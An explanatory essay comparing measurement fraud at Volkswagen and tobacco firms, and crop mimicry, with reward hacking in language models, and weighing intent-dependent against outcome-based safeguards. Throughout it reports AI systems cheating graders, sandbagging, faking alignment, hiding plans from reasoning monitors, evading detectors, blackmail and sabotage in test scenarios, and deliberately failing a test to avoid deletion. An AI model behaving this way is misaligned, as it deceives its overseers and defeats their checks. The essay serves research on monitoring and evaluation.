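
The cases do not separate the effect of intent from that of selection pressure. Volkswagen's managers decided to cheat, but they worked in an industry that rewarded cars with good test results and low prices. A company whose managers refused to cheat might have given up on diesel cars in the United States, leaving no scandal to study. All three cases are also well known because people exposed them, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often selection or planning corrupts a measurement.

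The mixture is less of a problem for someone who thinks training can produce planners. A company that keeps whatever scores well, and employs people able to think about the score, may resemble an advanced AI system more closely than a process without thought would. But this assumes the AI system contains something like those employees, which is what is in dispute.

### Mimicry as a cleaner comparison

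Selection has produced many kinds of deception in nature without planning. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) describes how a mimic fools a perceiver by taking on the appearance of something else. Some harmless moths deter bats by making the sounds of toxic moths. Some spiders attract and catch male moths by giving off the scent of females.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale of animal deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception, such as the camouflage of a stick insect, which cannot stop looking like a stick. The next level is conditioned deception, which an animal learns from experience. For example, a dog that gets attention when it limps may keep limping after its paw has healed. The highest level is tactical deception, which researchers have reported in primates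 and members of the crow family. The robot hand is closest to the dog, since it repeated what had earned a reward. Volkswagen's managers belong at the highest level.

Plants are the clearest comparison because they can't intend to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Vavilovian mimicry, in which weeds evolve to look like crops because farmers, who are in effect inspectors, pull up the weeds they recognize. Suppose a farmer removes 90 percent of the ordinary weeds in a rice field but only 80 percent of those that look slightly like rice. Twice as large a share of the lookalikes survives, so if all survivors leave equally many seeds, the odds of a weed being a lookalike double each season. If lookalikes start as 1 weed in 1,000, they make up about half of all the weeds after ten seasons. Those ten doublings multiply the odds by about 1,000, as the 230 small increases did in the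 training example.

A weed can therefore defeat a person's inspection without having any intelligence, so tampering does not always require intent. This does not mean that selection always leads to tampering. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that bases its definition of deception on studies of animal signals, claims that systems with enough capability and incentive will "inevitably" deceive when circumstances prompt them to. Yet many weeds look nothing like the crops around them, although they would benefit from the resemblance. The right variations may never have appeared, or may have done the plant more harm than good.

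Mimicry is also much less flexible than planning. If the farmer switched to purple rice, the green lookalikes would be easy to spot, and the population would need many seasons to adapt, if it could adapt at all. Volkswagen's engineers responded to a problem with their software by adding a check of the steering wheel, without waiting for thousands of cars to fail inspections.

Modern language models fall somewhere between deliberate deception and pure selection pressure. Before developers start rewarding them for good scores, the models learn from text by people who plan, including accounts of exams, audits and fraud. A robot hand that starts with random movements has to find a trick by accident, but a language model may already have learned from that text how Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. In that case, selection only has to strengthen an idea that came from people.

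## Whether trained AI systems tamper without meaning to

A language model trained on text about Volkswagen might cheat on a test because training strengthened a habit, or because it worked out that cheating would help it. Researchers can investigate which explanation is right in ways that historians of the companies could not, for example by training the same model twice with one condition changed. But they first need a definition of intent for a system that may have no conscious thoughts.

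### What would count as intent in a model

In 2023 Francis Ward and three co-authors proposed a formal definition of deception that refers only to behavior. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a war game. An army is strong 90 percent of the time and weak otherwise. It knows its strength, but its enemy does not. The army either defends or retreats, and the enemy sees which it does before deciding whether to attack. The army gains 2 points if it avoids an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak army means retreating.

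| Weak army's choice | Enemy attacks | Enemy holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Retreats | 1 | 3 |
| Defends | 0 | 2 |

The enemy wants to attack only weak armies, so it attacks any army that retreats. A weak army therefore gets 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending. If φ is the statement "the army is strong", S deceives T about φ when

I_S(D_T) and B_T(φ) and not φ and not B_S(φ)

Here I_S(D_T) means that S intentionally causes T's decision, and B_T(φ) and B_S(φ) mean that T and S believe φ. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. When a weak army defends, the enemy doesn't attack, but it would have attacked had it observed the weakness, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. An agent intends an outcome if it chooses an action in order to bring about that outcome. The weak army defends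 in order to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and get 3 points if the enemy were certain not to attack.

This definition is looser than the usual idea of deliberate deception. S must intend to influence T's decision, but doesn't have to intend that T believe something false. S also doesn't have to know that the belief is false, as long as S doesn't hold it. A tobacco executive who called cigarettes safe without caring whether they were could qualify.

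Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a fuller account of intention. An agent that chooses plan A intends a set of outcomes, Y, if there is some other plan, B, for which

expected score of A ≤ expected score of B with Y guaranteed

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. For the weak army, this is 2 ≤ 3. The requirement that no smaller set be enough excludes side effects. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys someone's car in the process, intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn. By this reasoning, Volkswagen's supervisors intended to get their cars approved but did not intend the pollution.

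Researchers rarely know what scores a model expects, so Ward and colleagues also proposed a behavioral test, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They applied it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One system had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the system, it still ran to the end, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many places did change course.

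The test can give false positives. GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Under the test, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Even a thermostat would count as intending to warm a room, because it stops heating when the room is already warm. A positive result shows that a system's behavior depends on an outcome, but not that the system thinks about that outcome.

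The robot hand that blocked the camera is a fairly clear example of tampering without intent, because it would probably fail even this test. If the camera showed a perfect grasp whatever the hand did, the hand would keep making the same movement until somebody retrained it.

### Actions and stated reasons

Language models provide more evidence about intent than a robot hand does, because they can write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can also look inside a model for patterns of numbers that represent ideas, such as being graded. A model's actions, written reasoning and internal representations do not always agree.

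In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with flawed scoring. Nobody told the models about the flaws, but both learned to exploit them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Kimi never announced that it was going to cheat, although some of its cheats took several steps. Similar training therefore led both models to tamper, but only GPT-OSS stated an intent to do so.

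The models' behavior on unfamiliar tasks suggests that they had learned a set of tricks more than a general aim. They cheated more often than untrained models and sometimes found new cheats. But they often tried the first trick they generated and then stopped, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy way to get a high score. They also cheated much more on software tasks, which made up nearly all of their training, than on other tasks.

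Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov then warned the models in very strong terms never to cheat. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the warning. Training rewarded attempts that ignored the warning, so the models may have learned to treat it as irrelevant rather than to defy it.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that models trained on programming tasks stated in their visible reasoning that they planned to cheat. When the researchers penalized such statements, models could learn to omit them and keep cheating. A company that punished employees for writing incriminating memos might get a similar result. Anyone who examined only the final model could wrongly conclude that it cheated without intending to.

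### What else models learn when they learn to cheat

Also in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks cooperated with people who had malicious aims, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its trainers' goals. AI researchers call this emergent misalignment, because it appears without anyone training the model to do these things.

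Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to pass them anyway. As a control, they trained other copies on a version in which the cheats did not work. They then put the models in situations that offered a reason to misbehave, such as a chance to frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than the controls. Misbehavior also rose at about the same point in training as cheating, which suggests that the misbehavior resulted from learning to cheat and was not the original motive for cheating.

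Some copies were told during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. They still learned to cheat, but in the other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. So the wider effect seems to depend on whether cheating breaks a rule or follows an instruction. Similarly, a person who cheats at cards because the host has announced a cheating game does not become less honest. The result suggests that the models learned something about the kind of act they were performing, though not necessarily that they intended harm.

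Jose and Stastny next tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of cheating, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Its stated view was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. Its misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, where higher is worse, against 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores was 1 in 126, or 0.8 percent, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine.

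Other researchers have found weaker effects. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, models in a reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute cheated consistently but misbehaved inconsistently in other settings. Yudelson and Ivanov's own models showed almost no misbehavior beyond the cheating.

| Models | How they learned of the cheats | Other misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Invented documents | Consistent |
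| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS (UK AI Security Institute) | Invented documents | Inconsistent |
| Llama 3.3 | Hints in the instructions | Clear increase |
| GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 | Their own attempts | Almost none |

One possible reason is that documents about cheating teach a model to group many separate tricks as one kind of misconduct, which it may associate with a malicious character. A model that finds the tricks by itself might not make that connection. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training, so comparing them cannot settle the question. GPT-OSS and Kimi can develop emergent misalignment, since both did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples.

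### Whether models learn to follow the grader

A model that behaves well may be doing what its developers want or what it expects a grader to reward. The two are hard to tell apart because graders usually reward what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and articles, which said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish their programming task only by breaking the promise.

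Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise if the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

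To check whether the later version was simply better at absorbing documents, the researchers also wrote documents about harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and fictional European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right one, but did less well with a model trained to please users.

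This is the best evidence so far for intent that arose from selection. OpenAI trained the model to get good scores, and its behavior came to depend increasingly on what it believed about the grader. By the behavioral test, the late version broke its promise partly to satisfy the grader. It is less clear that the model meant to deceive the supervisor, because the task required the promise and nobody tested whether the model would have made it without that requirement. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model described its plan as "explicit deception".

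All of the o3 results come from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce them with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result could mean the documents were not good enough. It could also mean that Olmo's training did not make it follow its grader, in which case training on scores does not always produce this habit.

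Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one question of style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model based on GPT-OSS, and from 2 to 15 in one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the GPT-OSS model had probably learned something broader than those specific cheats. This is hard to reconcile with Yudelson and Ivanov's impression of their own GPT-OSS model. Perhaps such a model readily follows a grader's preferences once they are known, but does little to discover them.

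### Why these traits spread

If a tendency to follow the grader helps a model score well on many tasks, training may strengthen that tendency even though nobody asked for it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments they have so far made mostly in words. Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that a trait can spread just because it accompanies high scores, and that traits accompanying low scores become rarer.

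The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict which behaviors will spread. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a language model on example answers, and many of its habits are already present at that stage. In each batch of training, the strength of a habit changes by

c × p × A

where p is the share of attempts that show the habit, A is how much better than average those attempts score, and c is a constant for the training method. As in the plainest form of gradient training, rare habits therefore grow slowly at first. The developers found that a habit's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted its growth more accurately than its starting frequency alone.

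A habit that is rare at the start of training can still become common if it is useful enough. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, varied tasks favor reasoning about the grader, and each tenfold drop in the starting frequency of such reasoning means the variety must grow by roughly the same factor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that such reasoning could develop in stages. A model first learns to exploit one weakness in one task, and may later learn a more general way of getting whatever an evaluator can be made to reward. Yudelson and Ivanov's models seem to have stayed close to the first stage, even though their tasks called for many different cheats.

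These theories explain how a trait could spread without anyone, including the model, intending it. They do not show whether the trait is itself an intention, because the formulas apply equally to a thoughtless habit and a deliberate plan.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

Volkswagen's software could cheat only because it recognized a test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models can learn to do something similar. In four controlled experiments, models learned shortcuts that included appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests and changing a score they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only performance would have missed the problem. These results are evidence that selection can produce test-dependent behavior, but not that the models understood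 what a test was for.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. One study gave models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test, and the models did better than chance. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that this does not show that a model can tell when it is being tested itself. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without being able to tell whether its own computer is indoors.

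More recent figures come closer to the models' own situation, though they concern awareness of a grader, which need not mean awareness of a test. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 on tasks designed to bring out reasoning about graders. The models discussed graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, they took such an action without discussing a grader.

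Anthropic has looked for the same awareness inside its models. In about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of it even though neither the task nor the model's visible reasoning mentioned grading. This awareness is not the same as an intention to cheat, just as a student who knows that an exam has started may simply work more carefully.

Good behavior is harder to interpret when a model treats a situation as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's wishes and a user's as a test, and did what the user wanted. Either a model devoted to its users or one trying to pass the test would do that. This is why Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs through training instead of simply stating the grader's preferences in the task.

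### Whether visible reasoning causes the act

When GPT-OSS writes "let's cheat" and then cheats, the sentence may help cause the cheating, or it may only accompany a choice the model would have made anyway. Selection could produce either. Suppose the sentence has no effect, and a model cheats in 10 percent of its attempts and writes the sentence before 60 percent of its cheats, or in 6 percent of all attempts. If training raises cheating to 90 percent of attempts, the sentence will appear in 54 percent. A researcher who saw both rise might conclude that the model had developed a plan, even though the sentence still had no effect.

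Researchers can test whether a model's stated plan to cheat affects its behavior by changing the plan and seeing whether the cheating changes. Baker and colleagues found that models can cheat without stating their plans openly. This does not show that the earlier statements had no effect, because the model may have moved its planning into vaguer language or into calculations it never wrote down. A written plan is more likely to matter when a cheat takes many steps and the model needs its notes to keep track of them.

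A model's visible reasoning can also leave out a cause of its answer. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers put hints about the right answer into test questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned relying on them only 20 to 30 percent of the time. Silence about a motive is therefore weak evidence that a model had none. An explicit statement of a motive is better evidence that the model had it, particularly if it explains a choice that would otherwise be strange. Anthropic found that a version of Claude Mythos had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If that reason did produce the choice, the model was trying to make whoever checked believe something false.

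Experiments on models' internal representations test this more directly. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unverbalized reasoning about graders. When the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was part of the cause of its behavior. This supports the idea that a goal-like state can arise from selection and influence behavior without appearing in the visible reasoning. It doesn't prove deception, because a model could use a representation of its grader to work out what a badly written task is asking for.

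### The comparison with research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that the study of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, has repeated the mistakes of several psychologists who believed in the 1960s and 1970s that they had taught apes to use human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim had mostly learned that making a lot of signs would bring food or tickling.

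Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in AI research. In one widely known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out computers. It is less widely known that a researcher suggested the website and operated the browser. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies have weak controls or no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Some experimenters give a model conflicting instructions, add a sinister story about shutdown or blackmail, and treat the result as evidence of a motive. Nobody would be alarmed by a model that wavered between recommending two desserts, though it would be doing much the same thing.

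Later studies address the complaint about controls fairly well. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of one model opposite beliefs, included authorities that should have mattered less, and based each rate of promise-breaking on about 300 attempts. Jose and Stastny compared cheating models with models that could not cheat, and repeated each kind of training four or five times. Yudelson, Ivanov and vigji all published results that contradicted what many people in the field expected, which is some protection against wishful thinking. The Claude Mythos example is revealing but remains an anecdote.

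The complaint about sinister stories still partly applies. The blackmail scenario that Jose and Stastny used is a variation on one that Summerfield and colleagues had criticized for steering the model towards blackmail. Comparing several models in the same scenario can show that training changed their behavior, but not how often they would behave this way in ordinary use. Many of the later studies come from the same small group of organizations, including Apollo Research, OpenAI and Redwood Research, so they provide weaker confirmation than the same number of independent studies would.

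Summerfield and colleagues also object to saying that models "know", "want" or "pretend". Formal definitions solve part of this problem. When Højmark and colleagues write that a model seeks reward, they mean that its behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader, and they can measure the change. They still have to assume that the invented documents altered those beliefs and little else. Ward and colleagues had defined intention before the criticism appeared, but few experimenters have applied their test directly by guaranteeing the outcome that a model seems to want.

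The hardest objection to answer is that a language model can play many characters. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not predict what he will do offstage. To show that a model has an aim of its own, researchers would need to find the same aim in many unrelated situations, including some that do not suggest a role. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested and accept that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. People at Volkswagen, by contrast, protected the same secret in presentations, a recall and meetings with regulators.

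## Which safeguards depend on intent

People who keep a secret leave evidence of it, such as emails, orders and deleted files, and one of them may tell somebody. A false reading that nobody planned leaves no such evidence, so an investigator who looks only for guilty people will miss it.

Some safeguards work only when someone intends to deceive, while others also catch unintended errors. If a grocer has rigged his scale, he may confess or his assistant may report him. If the scale drifted by itself, nobody has anything to confess, but an inspector with standard weights will still find the error.

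| Safeguard | If someone knows | If nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Seized documents | May reveal the deception | Contain only sincere reassurance |
| Whistleblowers and testimony | May reveal the deception | Nobody has anything to report |
| Punishment for fraud | May deter it | Deters nobody |
| Measurement by outsiders | Exposes the false reading | Exposes the false reading |
| Unpredictable test conditions | Make cheating harder to prepare | Make a lucky exploit less likely to work |
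| Separating those who measure from those who gain | Removes a motive to lie | Removes a pressure towards welcome results |

Punishment depends on intent only if the law requires proof of it. The threat of prison for fraud can't deter a manager who sincerely believes his product is safe, but a fine for any false reading, whatever he knew, gives him a reason to check. The 2023 German ruling that let car buyers claim compensation for a carmaker's negligence was a step toward such a rule.

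### How the three companies were caught

Patterson showed that Kehoe's "normal" people were polluted with lead, and the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagens on real roads, all without needing anyone to confess. Lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to hand over their files, but those files mainly showed what executives knew. Studies of smokers and of disease rates showed that low-tar cigarettes were no safer.

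Safeguards that depend on someone knowing about the cheating did more to explain the Volkswagen affair than to detect it. No whistleblower came forward in about nine years, and the 1998 settlements with makers of truck engines did not deter the company's supervisors. But the road tests did not settle the matter until an employee explained the software. Before that admission, regulators had threatened to withhold approval, which did not require proof of intent because the repaired cars were still polluting.

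Outsiders can also measure the wrong thing. A federal agency specified how the smoking machine puffed, and regulators set the schedule for the emissions test, but both procedures were fixed, so companies could design products around them. Public money paid for the 1926 study of leaded gasoline, but the study was short, and the men in its comparison group also carried lead. An independent tester therefore also needs test conditions that the company can't predict and a sound standard of comparison.

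### What happened when Europe tested cars on the road

Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass an emissions test on ordinary roads, with measuring equipment on board, as well as a laboratory test. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the Joint Research Centre, which does research for the European Commission, describes the results. The Centre had begun studying the method in 2007, and its tests had shown road emissions above the legal limits since 2012. Officials therefore had good measurements for years before carmakers had to act on them.

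The Centre has tested 117 cars on the road, about a quarter of them approved before the new requirement. Most of the earlier diesels emitted up to several grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, although their laboratory limits were 180 or 80 milligrams, depending on the standard. All the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules, both diesel and gasoline, met the road limit in the conditions the rules cover.

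The road limit is looser than the laboratory limit, to allow for uncertainty in the test and the portable equipment. Regulators multiply the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor", which was 2.1 at first:

80 × 2.1 = 168 milligrams per kilometer

They later cut the factor to 1.43 and then 1.1, which lowered the limit for diesels to about 114 milligrams and then 88. Many cars emitted less than the limit allowed. DieselNet's *ADAC* (2019) reports that the German motoring club ADAC tested 26 newer models on the road, and nearly all emitted less than 80 milligrams.

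These tests resemble the official one, so a car designed to pass that test might do well in them too. Roadside sensors are a more independent check because they measure cars as they pass, with no equipment on board. IVL's *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* pooled more than 200,000 roadside readings from four countries, and the averages agreed well with on-board measurements. According to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), roadside readings from 2013 to 2023 show that new diesels now emit almost as little nitrogen oxide as gasoline cars. For a long time before that, new generations of diesels had emitted more even as the limits fell.

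So tighter limits had achieved little while the test stayed the same. Road testing probably didn't cause all of the improvement, since the Volkswagen scandal had made cheating look riskier and European enforcement also became stricter in 2018. But unlike prosecution, road testing doesn't require the regulator to decide which engineers were honest, because a car that recognizes test rollers and a car with a thermal window that its engineers chose in good faith will both do badly on a cold road.

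Carmakers can still exploit the margin the test allows, known as the conformity factor, and the conditions the test doesn't cover. DUH, a German environmental group, pointed to a Ford Focus that emitted 119 milligrams in a valid road test and was legal only because of the conformity factor. Transport & Environment (2018) warned that many of the new models were not clean when customers drove them. Concawe (2020), the oil industry's research association, had different interests but also thought that cars that passed might struggle at very high speeds, in slow traffic or in the cold. A manufacturer could make a car clean in every condition the rules cover and neglect the rest, whether or not it planned to deceive anyone.

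Investigators can look for prohibited devices in older cars without reading internal company emails. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) set emission thresholds based on how an engine should behave and on tests of other vehicles, then used them to identify models in which a prohibited device was likely or almost certainly present.

### Visible reasoning as an internal document

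A model's visible reasoning is the closest thing AI researchers have to a company's internal documents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the grader usually scores only the final answer during training, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Similarly, tobacco scientists could be frank in their memos because they did not expect the public to read them.

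A model's written reasoning is useful only while it reflects what drives the model's behavior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that the reasoning may not match the model's internal computation, though the two are often meaningfully correlated. If developers penalize stated plans, a model can learn to omit them and keep cheating, which makes its reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. A habit that involves no plan may never appear in the text. Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to catch a model that plans in words, but finding no plan there is weak evidence that the model is honest. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published in December for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

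Someone also has to keep the evidence. American state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not specify which records they must preserve, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). A developer could lose a model's reasoning just by not storing it, whereas Volkswagen's employees had to delete files to get rid of evidence.

### Penalties as deterrence or selection

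A planner can respond to a penalty that it has never suffered. If cheating gains G, and a penalty F follows with probability q, then cheating pays only when

G > q × F

If a planner would gain 10 by cheating and has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, any penalty above 200 should deter it if it considers only the average result. A system that doesn't plan can't make this calculation. Training changes such a system only by penalizing something it has actually done, and only if the grader detects it.

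That makes the penalty another selection pressure. In a hypothetical example, a model works honestly in 50 percent of its attempts, cheats in ways the detector catches in 49 percent, and cheats in ways it misses in 1 percent. Each round of training multiplies the ratio of detectable cheating to honest work by 0.8, and the ratio of undetected cheating to honest work by 1.1.

| Rounds | Honest | Detectable cheating | Undetected cheating |
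|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 20 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| 40 | 52% | Under 0.1% | 48% |

A developer who relied on the detector would think cheating had almost disappeared, when it would actually be nearly as common as at the start and much harder to find.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, observed something similar in a real model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to solve programming problems, and told it to pass the visible tests "by any means necessary". A detector gave each attempt a suspicion score, ψ, from 0 to 1, and the model's reward was

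R − λψ

where R is 1 if the attempt passed the tests and 0 if it failed, and λ sets the size of the penalty. One detector judged programs by the words in them. With λ at 10, the model's cheats gradually lost their telltale comments, and after 240 training steps the detector gave 339 of 344 cheats a score below 0.5. Cheating had returned to 46 percent of the passing attempts. A second detector, which read the model's internal states and had played no part in the training, still flagged 96 percent of the cheats.

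This could have happened without the model planning it. If a few early cheats happened to lack comments, they would have escaped the penalty, and training would have made them more common. Soubki and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded a small model for correctly answering arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow them, and in later tests it followed almost every wrong hint. Following hints coincided with reward in that experiment, as going undetected can when detected cheating is penalized.

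But penalties can also work well. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on the internal-state detector, with λ at 2 or 10, cheating fell from 82–91 percent of passing attempts to 1–5 percent. Honest passes rose from 5–8 percent of all attempts to 27–32 percent. Even a detector based on simple features of the finished program remained effective for 240 steps. Evasion therefore depends partly on how easily a cheat can be changed to fool the detector, and deleting comments is easy. The experiments were short and used one small model, so they do not show how long a good detector would remain effective against a more capable model.

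The size of the penalty also mattered. With λ at 0.5, a fully detected cheat still earned 0.5 while an honest failure earned nothing, and cheating stayed at 81 percent of passing attempts. With λ at 10, a fully detected cheat earned −9. A larger penalty also makes evading detection more valuable, because an undetected cheat earns 1 at either setting.

Penalties can deter the people who train a model even if they can't deter the model. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* says jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate. A developer who expects this has a reason to look for tampering, whatever the model intends.

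### Checks kept out of training

Training cannot directly teach a model to evade a detector that never affects its score. But developers can accidentally let the detector influence which model they choose. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that repeatedly adjusting a model against a test is another form of selection. If each version of a flawed model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 versions has about an 88 percent chance of finding one that passes.

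A model can also undermine a separate check if it recognizes the test. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that gives a model 1,000 programming tests and releases it only if it passes them all. If a misaligned model writes unsafe code at random in 1 percent of tasks, its chance of passing is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it can always tell a test from real work, it can pass every test and write unsafe code after release, so the company learns nothing about its aims from the tests.

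If the model cannot tell the difference, planning helps it very little. Suppose it writes unsafe code in a share d of all tasks. The average number of unsafe programs that reach users is then

10,000 × d × (1 − d)^1000

This is at most about 3.7, whether d results from a plan or an unthinking habit, because a model that misbehaves more often usually fails the tests and one that misbehaves less often does less harm.

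Real models fall between these extremes. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. If the misaligned model in the example behaved perfectly in the 800 tests it recognized, its chance of passing the other 200 would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Recognizing a test does not mean that a model will behave differently in it, but developers can no longer assume that a clean result reflects how the model behaves in ordinary use. O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators more access to models, including their internal workings, and monitoring models after release, which, like roadside sensing, measures what happens in ordinary use.

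### Why intent still matters

Some researchers think it is a mistake to focus on outcomes and ignore motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that models that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently after release, depending on their motives. An outcome check covers only the situations where someone uses it, so developers need some idea of what a model will do elsewhere.

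A planner can also adapt to a new check before anyone has penalized it, but a robot hand that has learned to block one camera would probably fail if the developers moved the camera, and would need more training to find another exploit. Unpredictable conditions are therefore likely to stop many unplanned exploits, though a capable planner may adapt to them.

Developers might weaken this advantage if they also trained on the varied conditions, since varied training may favor general reasoning about the grader over narrow habits. Keeping some of the varied tests out of training would reduce this risk.

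The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that the kind of intent matters as well. Developers can offer a model a real reward for bad behavior and see whether it accepts, which Carlsmith calls an "honest test". A model that wants only a high score in the current task should accept and reveal itself. A model with long-term aims might refuse because it expects to gain more by staying hidden. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which a model that wants a high score has no reason to do. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

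Carlsmith also sees a possible advantage in dealing with a planner. If exposure would ruin its long-term plans, it may avoid any misbehavior until it is extremely confident that nobody will catch it. Random checks could then keep it honest for a while even if they never caught it misbehaving, but they could not deter habitual misbehavior in this way.
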